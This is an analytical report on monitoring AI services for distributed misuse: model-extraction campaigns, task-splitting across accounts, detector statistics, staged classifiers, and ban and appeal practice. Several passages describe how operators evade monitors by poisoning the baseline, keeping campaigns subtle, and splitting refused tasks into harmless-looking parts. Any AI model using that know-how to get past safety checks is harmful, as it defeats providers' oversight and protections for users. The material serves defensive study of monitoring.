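Failures tend to come in runs, because someone who has forgotten a password usually fails more than once. The standard deviation of the count was 4.24, but it would have been about 2.6 if every attempt had been independent. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the probability of failure vary between batches. A model that assumed independence would have predicted too few false alarms.

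Raising *H* reduces false alarms but delays detection. With *H* at 10, the model predicted one false alarm per 144 batches and detection of an attack after three batches. With *H* at 20, it predicted one false alarm per 3,720 batches and detection after five. At the laboratory's average of five batches a day, the higher setting should give about one false alarm every two years, although Javed and Paxson put it at two a year. After they removed suspected attackers from the data, the rule raised 12 false alarms in eight years instead of the expected four, perhaps because the normal failure rate changed from year to year.

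After an alarm, Javed and Paxson had to find the machines responsible. They first removed the machine with the most failed logins and checked whether the alarm persisted. In about three-quarters of cases it didn't, which meant that one machine had caused the alarm. In the other cases, they excluded anyone who had previously logged in successfully from the same machine under the same username, then looked, partly by hand, for machines that had tried the same servers or usernames.

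This process found 90 attack periods and raised nine false alarms. Javed and Paxson grouped the attacks into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines, and estimated that only 37 of those machines were harmless. The machines averaged about two attempts per server per hour. A counter covering the whole network could have caught many of the campaigns, but at least three would have escaped it too. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of them.

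The study couldn't measure how many campaigns the method missed, because nobody knew how many there had been. It also had advantages that an AI provider lacks. Failed logins are easy to count, and a record of earlier successful logins clears many innocent users. Requests to an AI model have no equally obvious sign of trouble to count.

### Comparing whole windows of AI traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, avoid having to choose a feature. They compute an embedding of every request in a window of traffic and compare the whole set with embeddings of earlier harmless requests. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a function that gives two requests a similarity near 1 if their embeddings are close and near 0 if they are far apart:

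MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the harmless sample − 2 × average similarity between them.

If both sets have the same mix of requests, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.34, 0.30 and 0.29, the result is 0.34 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. To decide whether that is unusual, the provider compares many pairs of harmless samples and sets the threshold so that 95% of the results fall below it, which doesn't require any examples of attacks.

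Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of harmless requests and requests from published techniques for copying models. Each window had 1,500 requests. The method flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and caught every window where at least a quarter of the requests came from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%, or 75 requests.

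Larger windows helped for the same reason that pooling accounts does. On five of the combinations, the method caught 1.2% of windows with a 5% attacker share when windows had 100 requests, and 74.4% when they had 1,500. In the main test, a rival method that first scores each request separately caught more of the windows with a 5% attacker share (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows.

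These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a large service. The campaign in the diluted example accounts for only 0.2% of traffic, far below the lowest share that Liu and colleagues tested. In many of their combinations, the harmless requests came from a narrow task, such as classifying film reviews, which makes requests on other subjects easier to detect. The harmless windows also came from the same collection as the comparison sample, so the tests didn't include any change in normal traffic.

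### When normal traffic changes

Real traffic changes all the time. A new model may attract programmers, an election brings political questions, and a homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems. A test that only checks whether a difference exceeds chance will flag these changes, because they are real. In the diluted example, if the feature's normal share moves between 1.00% and 1.01% from week to week, the count changes by 10,000, which is five times the campaign's excess. Waiting may not help, because a lasting change in ordinary use also builds up in a cumulative sum.

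Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether such campaigns could be detected in a year of real chatbot conversations. The study replaced 50 ordinary accounts with campaign accounts that sent no more requests than a typical user, then tried to detect the campaign each week. Liu and colleagues' method was meant to raise false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks but raised them in 11.6%. It caught a campaign of generated mathematics problems in 60% of weeks. Higher Criticism, applied to scores for individual accounts, caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks and raised false alarms in 7.5%.

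Khilar's own test looks for a group of accounts whose requests differ in the same way from the previous four weeks' traffic. It then compares how strongly the group concentrates on a broad topic with how many near-duplicate requests it contains. Because both figures come from the same group, a change that affects everyone largely cancels out. The test detected the mathematics campaign in 93% of weeks, with false alarms in 0.7%, but it detected a campaign with a broader mix of tasks in only 1%.

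When the test caught a campaign, almost every account it flagged belonged to that campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. For a campaign with 50 accounts, that is 6 to 16. Investigators can start from these accounts, but banning only them would leave most of the campaign running.

An alarm also doesn't show what the requests are for. When Khilar simulated customers using 3 or 10 accounts to evaluate the model on a standard set of mathematics questions, the same test raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. To stand out, a campaign has to differ from ordinary traffic more than the most distinctive group of innocent users does that week.

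The campaigns in these tests made up at least 14% of the accounts, far more than a real campaign is likely to reach. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that detected campaigns reliably with an acceptable rate of false alarms. In one experiment, detection failed because the test stopped selecting the right accounts. As the campaign's share fell from 20% to 0.5%, detection fell from 100% to zero, yet the campaign's accounts would still have triggered an alarm if the test had examined them as a group.

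Account linking could supply part of that group. When Khilar gave the system 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might find through shared cards or devices, it recovered 96–100% of the full set. A real provider would probably do worse, because the experiment assumed the provider knew the campaign's size, and it used thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test data.

A provider also needs a long record to know how often its alarms are false. In Khilar's study, one setting produced no false alarms in 960 samples, but the samples came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week reflect the same news and trends. The real rate could therefore still be as high as 12% of weeks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a provider would need about 300 harmless weeks, or nearly six years, without a false alarm.

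### When the campaign becomes part of normal traffic

If a provider keeps updating its record of normal traffic to account for drift, a patient operator can grow a campaign slowly enough that its requests enter the record and the provider comes to treat them as normal. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this kind of poisoning, and a defence against it, in a system for detecting attacks on computer networks.

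Liu and colleagues tested the effect by adding attackers' requests to the supposedly harmless sample and recalculating the threshold.

| Attackers' share of the "harmless" sample | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack requests caught | Windows with 10% attack requests caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
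| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the sample is attack requests, a window with the same share looks normal, and a clean window looks unusual because it lacks them. The method then flags most of the harmless windows and almost none of the matching attacks. A surge in false alarms can indicate a poisoned record, although drift can also cause one.

In Khilar's study, detection fell sharply for every method, and almost to zero for two of them, when a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the thresholds. Liu and colleagues recommend starting the record of normal traffic with requests that the provider trusts and controlling what is added later. A provider could also keep an old record alongside a recent one, since a slow campaign that has blended into last month's traffic may still stand out from last year's. But an old record becomes unreliable as ordinary traffic changes.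 When Khilar set thresholds on early weeks and never updated them, they raised false alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks.

An operator can also gain time by making the campaign less distinctive. If each week provides independent evidence, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) ÷ *D* weeks,

where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm and *D* measures how much the weekly results differ with and without the campaign. For a normally distributed weekly score that the campaign raises by δ standard deviations, *D* is δ²/2. With α at 1%, a campaign that raises the score by one standard deviation takes about nine weeks to detect. One that raises it by half as much takes about 37 weeks, which is much longer than the Alibaba campaign's known activity from May to July.

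## How many innocent users would be flagged, and what should follow an alert?

When harmful conversations are rare, most of a monitor's alerts are false, even if it classifies nearly every conversation correctly. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 60% of the harmful ones and 1.5% of the rest, rates close to the online monitor's in one of its tests. In a million conversations, it would flag 60 of the 100 harmful ones and about 15,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

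People tend to overlook this because they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the thing it looks for is. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the point to software that detects break-ins to computer systems. If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of conversations that are harmful, then

share of alerts that are right = *b* × recall ÷ [*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate].

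With a base rate this low, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall from 60% to 100% would raise the share of correct alerts to only 0.7%, while cutting the false-positive rate by 99% would raise that share to 29%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 6 in every 100,000 harmless conversations.

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught every attack could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries. Citing research on power station and factory staff, Axelsson suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false, and then ignore the real ones too.

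### What a second check changes

Suppose a second, more careful check keeps 90% of the correct alerts and only 2% of the false ones. That leaves 54 correct alerts and about 300 false ones, so about 15% of the remaining alerts are correct. At ten minutes per alert, a person could review them in 59 hours, compared with about 2,500 hours without the second check, but the provider would miss six more harmful conversations.

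The second check may reject fewer than 98% of the false alerts if it reads the same text as the first, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones that already looked harmful. It probably helps more when it adds information, such as the account's history or its links to other accounts.

Providers already screen in stages. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, describes how OpenAI checks GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse. A fast classifier picks out the relevant topics, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. Google DeepMind's first stage is a probe, a small classifier that runs on the main model's internal activity. The probe passes about 8% of traffic to a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on finding objects in images, where a first step that took little computation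 ruled out nearly everything that wasn't the object.

The computing cost of the first stage is modest. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web requests for attacks, estimates that screening ten million short requests a day would cost $93,000 or $614,000 a year, depending on the model. Screening longer conversations would cost more. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude, according to *Exstill*.

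Human review is much more expensive. If the first stage flags 1.5% of ten million requests a day, it produces 150,000 daily alerts. At ten minutes per alert and $30 an hour, having people review them all would cost $750,000 a day. A second model that costs one cent per alert would cost $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year. A provider of that size can therefore afford human review only for the alerts that are left after a model has sorted them.

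A first stage that uses little compute can also discard attacks that the second stage would have caught. In one test in *Escalate or Close*, the first stage forwarded the most suspicious 20% of requests. With a very simple first stage, the two stages together caught 19% of a kind of attack that was missing from the training data. A better first stage raised this to 79%, but the second-stage model caught 99% when it was run on every request.

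### Mistakes about whole groups

Cross-account monitors judge groups of accounts, so a single mistake can affect everyone in a group. Suppose a monitor judges accounts one at a time and wrongly bans 0.1% of them. Ten companies with 300 employees each would lose about three accounts in total, and colleagues could cover for the people affected. A monitor that judges each company as a group and wrongly bans 0.1% of companies would ban the same number of people on average, but about one company in 1,000 would lose all 300 accounts at once while the others lost none.

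Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts in April 2026. In an email quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic said that automated systems had found many signs of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them, but it didn't identify the rule Belo had supposedly broken. Access returned after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), and Belo's technology chief said the ban had apparently been a false positive. The signals that triggered the ban remain unknown, so the case isn't evidence against any particular way of linking accounts, but it suggests that human review can fail to stop a mistaken ban on a whole company.

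Some innocent groups are especially likely to look coordinated:

- A school class may open 30 accounts in one lesson, on one network, and paste in the same assignment.
- A security team may spend a week asking about weaknesses in one system. Each request looks slightly suspicious, and together they resemble a divided hacking campaign. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warns that its monitors may affect such professionals.
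- Translators at an agency may use a shared template all day, and if they work for a court or a newspaper, the texts may include threats or propaganda.

Requiring several signals before flagging a group spares most of the innocent groups that a single signal would flag. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 innocent groups for three independent signals, each of which appears in 2% of innocent groups and 80% of campaigns. Using only one of the signals would wrongly flag about 200 groups. Requiring all three would wrongly flag fewer than one on average, but would catch only 51% of campaigns. Requiring any two would wrongly flag about 12 groups and catch 90% of campaigns.

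Requiring all three signals doesn't protect the school class or colleagues in one office, because their signals aren't independent. If 1% of the 10,000 groups are like this, the provider would still flag those 100 groups. It should therefore also look for separate evidence that a group is doing harm.

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a lawful reseller or app maker can limit the damage from an alert by attaching a separate identifier to each of its users. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the entire organisation. This relies on honest labelling, because a reseller could split one customer's requests among many identifiers.

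### Matching the response to the evidence

A response does more good than harm if it is likely enough that the account belongs to a campaign. Let *p* be that probability, *B* the harm that the response would prevent if the account does belong to one, and *C* the cost to the user if it doesn't. The response is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Suppose extra checks on an account would prevent 50 units of harm if the user is guilty and cause 1 unit of harm through delays if the user is innocent. The checks are worthwhile if *p* is above 2%. If a ban would prevent 100 units of harm but cause an innocent user 300, it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 75%. Only 0.4% of the first monitor's alerts are right, which is too few to justify either response, so the provider should only keep watching. After the second check, 15% are right, which is enough to justify extra checks but not a ban.

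A provider needs less evidence to act when the possible harm is very serious, so it may reasonably refuse a single request about a dangerous pathogen on weak evidence, but would need much stronger evidence to close the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists severity and earlier violations among the factors that determine a penalty, but specifies no required level of certainty. The following table shows one way to match responses to evidence.

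| Response | Evidence that could support it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One weak signal, such as an unusual cluster | Some loss of privacy |
| Slow down | Several suspicious requests in recent activity | Delays |
| Limit features | Repeated requests in a dangerous field, with no known legitimate purpose | Specialists can't do some of their work |
| Ask for identification | Independent signs that accounts share an operator, but an unclear purpose | Time and personal data; lost access for people without documents |
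| Suspend for a set period | Evidence of harm that a person has reviewed | Days of lost work |
| Ban the whole group | Separate, reviewed evidence that the accounts share an operator and that the operator is doing harm | Everyone in the group loses access |

OpenAI already slows some accounts down with extra checks. After an account sends many risky requests about hacking or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run an extra check on everything it sends to certain models, even on unrelated subjects. OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule. The checks end when the account's recent activity no longer meets the criteria, so a user flagged by mistake can return to normal service without an appeal.

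Limits on features are more controversial when users can't see them. Anthropic had planned, without telling users, to make Claude Fable 5 less effective on some requests about developing advanced AI models. After an outcry in June 2026, it apologised and made the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades requests over national security concerns. A hidden limit gives an operator less warning, but an innocent user can't challenge a decision they don't know about and may rely on the worse answer.

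An identity check can help an innocent user clear up a suspicion. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie, and also asks organisations for a registration number (*Identity verification on Claude*). An Anthropic spokesperson said the checks apply to a small number of flagged users and let them appeal instead of losing their accounts (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*). OpenAI allows no exceptions to its own checks (*Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*), which could shut out a legitimate user who has no accepted document. Another limitation is that a check identifies the account holder but doesn't show what the account is used for.

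AI companies also take temporary measures against organisations. OpenAI's suspensions for suspected hacking last seven days unless the customer gets them lifted sooner. Anthropic puts organisations "on hold" because of unusual activity, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Their members' own accounts can stay in good standing, and any member can ask for a review.

### Banning at once or watching longer

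Once a provider is confident that it has found part of a campaign, it can ban those accounts immediately or keep watching them to find the rest. An immediate ban stops some of the harm. But the operator then knows that the provider has found something, and may change the cards, devices or prompts that would have revealed the other accounts. Alibaba, for example, switched to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first.

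Whether it is better to ban accounts immediately or wait depends on how much a ban would set back the investigation. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 accounts, each limited to 100 requests a day, and the provider has found 200 of them. If it waits five days, it will have found 900.

| Choice | Requests sent over the next 20 days |
|---|---:|
| Wait five days, then ban 900 accounts | 650,000 |
| Ban 200 now; the operator changes its methods, and the provider finds no more accounts | 1,600,000 |
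| Ban 200 now; the operator changes nothing, and the provider bans another 700 after five days | 550,000 |

Waiting is much better than banning early if the early ban would ruin the investigation, and slightly worse if it wouldn't. The example assumes that the operator opens no new accounts and that every request does equal harm.

For hacking, a delay of five days could be disastrous. In one break-in that Anthropic attributes to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attackers went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Distillation does its damage more gradually, but another week of watching would have given Alibaba about 20 million more exchanges at its peak rate. A victim of the fake dating apps might also object to a provider that let the deception continue to study it.

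A provider can sometimes stop the harm and keep watching by refusing the harmful requests while leaving the accounts open. Refusals also warn whoever runs the accounts, though perhaps less obviously than closing them would, because ordinary users get refusals too. If the harm is immediate or irreversible, the provider should stop it first, even if it then learns less about the network. Watching longer makes more sense when a campaign is slow or the links between accounts are uncertain, because the extra evidence may also clear innocent accounts.

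### What providers publish about bans and appeals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
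|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled in 2026, but we can't tell from this how many bans were wrong. Reversals amounted to 0.4% of bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million innocent accounts would have lost access in six months. The true number is probably lower, because someone who runs thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal. But innocent people may also give up or open another account, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

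Anthropic gives no reasons for the bans in these totals, so the increase could come from reseller accounts, a new detection method, more users or something else. The totals also don't show how many banned accounts belonged to groups, how many bans a person reviewed before they took effect, or how long appeals took. It's also unclear whether Belo's 60 accounts would count as 60 bans or as one.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. Reports under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, supply only some of the missing figures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the data cover only EU users and count warnings as suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features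 of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025.

Appeal figures can also leave out mistakes that a company corrects by itself. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended an unstated number of users and restored their access within about three hours, according to a copy of its status log in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an employee referred to a "mass suspension event" but dated it to July. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation, and support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

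Outsiders would need the underlying evidence to check a ban. Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases, social media platforms can't or won't supply the content needed for an independent review. Bans for coordination would be even harder to review because the evidence includes other people's accounts.

A provider could estimate its error rate by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone had appealed. If they found 20 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the error rate would be about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. Across 11.4 million bans, that would be roughly 130,000 to 330,000 wrongly banned accounts. The provider would need a separate sample of banned groups, because a random sample of accounts could easily miss a small company like Belo.

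## What can no monitor detect when accounts cannot be linked?

A second check on an alert helps only if it finds evidence that distinguishes campaigns from innocent users. For some tasks split across accounts, the provider's records contain no such evidence. Sun and colleagues proved a limit on what any monitor can achieve in that situation, however capable its underlying model is.

### Two worlds with identical records

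Suppose three new accounts each ask for one part of a job application: a cover letter, a CV and practice answers for an interview. The accounts could belong to one operator who combines the answers into a fraudulent application, or to three strangers who are each looking for work. The wording, times and account details are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

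A monitor's decisions depend on its records, so if the records are identical with or without fraud, the decisions will be too. Any rule that stops the fraud would therefore also block at least one honest person when there is no fraud. Making the decisions partly random doesn't help, because the chance of a block would be the same in both cases. Blocking everyone would stop the fraud, but the provider still wouldn't know whether there had been any.

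More computation doesn't help either. The provider could compare embeddings, have a stronger model summarise all three conversations, or inspect the draft answers before sending them, but the results would be the same in both worlds because they depend on the same records. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish memory from evidence, since a monitor with memory can preserve a clue about who combines the answers but can't create one.

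The two worlds need not be equally likely. If all three accounts had named the same obscure employer within a minute of each other, one operator would be the better guess. The limit applies fully when innocent people regularly produce the same records as an operator.

### What protection costs

To be certain of stopping every split task, the provider has to block at least one necessary part of each. One is enough, because the task fails without it. The provider can turn away the fewest harmless users by blocking the necessary part that the fewest of them want.

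Suppose harmless users send ten cover letter requests like the operator's, eight for a CV and four for interview practice. The provider can't tell the operator's interview request from the four harmless ones. To block it with probability *r*, the provider has to block each of the others with the same probability, so it blocks an average of 4*r* harmless requests. Getting the same protection by blocking cover letters instead would block an average of 10*r* harmless requests.

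Now add a second harmful task, whose least wanted part attracts six harmless requests. Full protection against both tasks costs 4 + 6 = 10 harmless requests. Let *D* be this total, and let *B* be the average number of harmless requests that the provider is willing to block. If the provider protects every task equally, the lowest possible share of attack tasks that the operator completes is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

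With a *D* of 10, the operator completes 90% of tasks if the provider accepts one false block, 50% if it accepts five, and none if it accepts ten. The provider can reach this limit with a single random draw. To block one harmless request on average, it takes a 10% chance of blocking every request for the two chosen parts and a 90% chance of blocking nothing.

A provider that cares only about the average across tasks can do slightly better by first stopping the tasks that require blocking the fewest harmless requests. Blocking every request for interview practice stops one of the two tasks and blocks four harmless requests, while stopping half of the attempts at each task would block five.

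The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The operator asks for each part only once. Repeated attempts weaken defences further.
- The operator can't complete a task without the listed parts.
- Tasks have no parts in common. When Sun and colleagues let tasks share 80% of their parts, the cost of full protection fell by about a quarter, because one block could disrupt several tasks.
- Every request for a part is equally likely to be the operator's, given everything the provider can see.
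- The provider recognises perfectly what each request supplies and knows which part of each task is least in demand. A real provider would do worse.

### Why it matters whether ordinary users are recognisable

The fourth assumption can be wrong in a way that helps the provider. Even if nothing links the operator's accounts to one another, the provider may recognise many of its ordinary users, which makes unfamiliar accounts more suspicious.

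Sun and colleagues measured the difference on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. Each task had an average of 125 harmless requests, about 22 of them for the part requested least often. If every harmless request seems to come from a new user, stopping every task means blocking 1,998 harmless requests, or 17.5%. A provider willing to block at most 1% of harmless requests can block only about 114, and the operator completes 94% of the tasks.

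When ordinary users are recognisable, the provider can stop the operator completely while blocking only about 0.8% of harmless requests. In this version, all the harmless requests for a part come from one stable group, such as a company whose staff need the same kind of help every week. The operator's requests come from new accounts. The provider picks one part of each task and blocks only the first request for it from any group it hasn't seen before. This blocks one harmless request per task, or 91 in total.

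The same rule blocks 91 harmless requests in one version and 1,998 in the other, only because more harmless users look new in the second. Sun and colleagues also tried random groupings between the two extremes, with a 1% limit on false blocks. The operator completed 80% of the tasks in the median grouping, and between 36% and 91% in nine groupings out of ten.

These groupings show how much the answer can vary, but not where a real service would fall. A provider with many long-standing business customers might be closer to the favourable end than one with a popular free app. The rule also puts the whole burden on newcomers and gives little protection against an operator who has established accounts, such as stolen ones.

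### Ten policies on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues drew the tasks from 491 synthetic programming exercises in cybersecurity, which they ran only in a closed test environment. They kept a task if two commercial models refused it outright and a local model without safeguards couldn't complete it alone but could finish it with a commercial model's answers to the separate parts. Of the 262 tasks that passed, 91 had at least ten comparable harmless requests for every part.

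The researchers had models write the harmless requests, which asked for the same functions in ordinary settings. They kept a request only if the code in the answer passed the same tests as the code the attacker needed. They also rotated which of the matching requests served as the attacker's, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising a style of writing.

Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of the comparable harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests taken from real chatbot conversations. The researchers tuned each policy on one set of tasks and tested it on two others, one with 21 tasks similar to those used for tuning and one with 23 tasks of kinds the monitors had not encountered.

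The ten policies included doing nothing and an idealised policy that had perfect information about which part each request supplied. The table gives results for one attempt per part. The last row shows an additional reference that also had perfect information about who would combine the answers.

| Policy | Similar tasks: completed by the attacker | Similar tasks: comparable harmless requests blocked | New kinds of task: completed by the attacker | New kinds of task: comparable harmless requests blocked |
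|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a ready-made safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Online monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Model that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
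| Model that reads a neutral list of parts supplied | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Automatic matching of requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect recognition of parts, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Reference: also knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the ten gave lasting protection within the limits. On the similar tasks, the best policy within both limits still let the attacker complete 97.6%. On the new kinds of task, the running-summary monitor stopped nearly everything, but only by refusing almost two-thirds of the comparable harmless requests.

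Poorly chosen thresholds explain some but not most of these results. Sun and colleagues also searched for the best possible thresholds on the new tasks, which a real provider couldn't do in advance. With at most 1% of comparable harmless requests blocked, the attacker still completed 96% of the tasks. With at most 10% blocked, it still completed 60%.

The results for TwinGate and the online monitor are weak evidence about the original systems. The version of TwinGate in the main comparison read less than 5% of a typical request. The online monitor's second stage used a much smaller model than the original and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Every comparable harmless request began with the same background text, so those 400 characters almost never included the question. For both systems, the setting that met the limits during tuning blocked nothing.

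The idealised policy is more informative because it had none of these limitations. It recognised every part perfectly and had a record of all users' requests, yet it had to block 22.3% of the comparable harmless requests to stop every similar task. The theoretical minimum for the same set of requests is lower, at about 17.1%, because it assumes hindsight, whereas a live policy has to decide on each request before later ones arrive.

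When this policy kept a separate record for each account or linked group, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped no attacks that used a new account for each part. Its records did not connect those accounts to one operator. A single record for everyone combines requests from unrelated users as if they were working together.

### Why live monitors did better in earlier tests

The limit doesn't contradict the more encouraging results for live monitors, because those tests used different harmless users. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, the monitor only had to distinguish hacking exercises from ordinary coding and web tasks, not one person's hacking exercise from another's.

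Sun and colleagues' test of TwinGate had a similar gap. One of their examples splits an arson plan into questions about overloaded circuits, old wiring and electrical cords. Electricians and home inspectors ask such questions too, but the test didn't include a matching set of requests from them.

Sun and colleagues' later experiment shows how much results depend on which harmless requests are used for comparison. Five of the eight monitors distinguished parts of harmful tasks from unrelated requests very well, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But after the researchers removed the shared background text, all eight had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance, when distinguishing the original attack requests from comparable harmless ones. The monitors could detect much of what people were asking for, but this was almost no help in predicting who would combine the answers.

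The online monitor also had many more related traces to collect, because the hacking projects it monitored were long, while the tasks in the later experiment averaged four parts.

Which test is more realistic depends on how many innocent people make the same requests. Many security professionals ask how to scan a network, but unrelated people rarely send dozens of requests about the same company's servers. A monitor may therefore work well against an attack on one company but poorly when someone splits a question about a common technique across accounts.

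An overall false-positive rate can hide this problem. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, comparable requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. Wrongly blocking 25.5% of them, as the idealised policy does, would affect fewer than 2 in every 10,000 harmless requests. The provider's overall false-positive rate would look excellent, but specialists in the affected field would have a quarter of their requests blocked. Future tests of monitors should report results for these specialists separately.

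### Why volume campaigns have less cover

A small task split across accounts is hard to find because innocent requests can be combined in so many ways. Suppose an operator splits a task into four requests, and 1,000 harmless users also ask for each part in the same week. There are about a trillion ways to choose one request for each part, and only one of them is the operator's. The operator leaves only four exchanges to find, whereas Anthropic had more than 13 million from which to identify the MiniMax campaign.

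Volume campaigns have less cover because large groups of innocent users rarely behave in the same way by chance. Khilar gives a limit that makes this precise. Suppose an innocent group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. No test can then detect the campaign in more than

α/π

of the weeks in which it is active. With false alarms in 1% of weeks and innocent look-alikes in half of them, the best possible detection rate is 2%. If look-alikes appear in only 2% of weeks, the limit rises to 50%, and if they appear in fewer than 1%, this limit disappears. Four strangers who happen to want the four parts of a task probably turn up every week. Two hundred strangers who each want ten comments against the same road probably don't.

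Volume also becomes harder to hide as it grows. Suppose a campaign wants mathematics answers, and a share *p* of ordinary requests already concern mathematics. If the rest of its requests look ordinary, the number of extra mathematics requests it can hide among *n* requests is about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n* ln(1/α)).

In Khilar's data, mathematics made up 1.48% of ordinary users' requests (*p*). A campaign that sends 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks could include 291 mathematics requests and still match ordinary users, and could hide about 51 more. A campaign four times as large could hide only twice as many extra requests. The calculation assumes the provider already knows which accounts to watch, so in practice an operator could hide more.

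Concealment can also make the stolen answers less useful. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 exchanges from each type of simulated campaign. Training on the undisguised campaign raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 10.4 points, while training on the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. This evidence is limited because it comes from one small model and one test. Concealment did not reduce the benefit when a model already had the skill and needed only to learn the answer format.

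In the same study, Khilar also tested the detectors on campaigns that disguised nothing, using 17 weeks of chatbot traffic set aside for a final test. The detectors caught these campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. However, the campaigns made up an unrealistically large share of accounts, as in Khilar's other tests.

High volume can also make it possible to link accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the timing patterns that arise when one program spreads its work over many accounts. Suppose the program runs eight workers across 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request. Each account is busy about 20% of the time. If the accounts belonged to 40 unrelated people, the number busy at once would average eight but vary by about 2.5 in either direction. With eight workers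 that rarely pause, the number stays close to eight.

Khilar measures this with the ratio

*R* = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the variances of the individual accounts.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. *R* is about 1 for unrelated accounts and lower for accounts that take turns.

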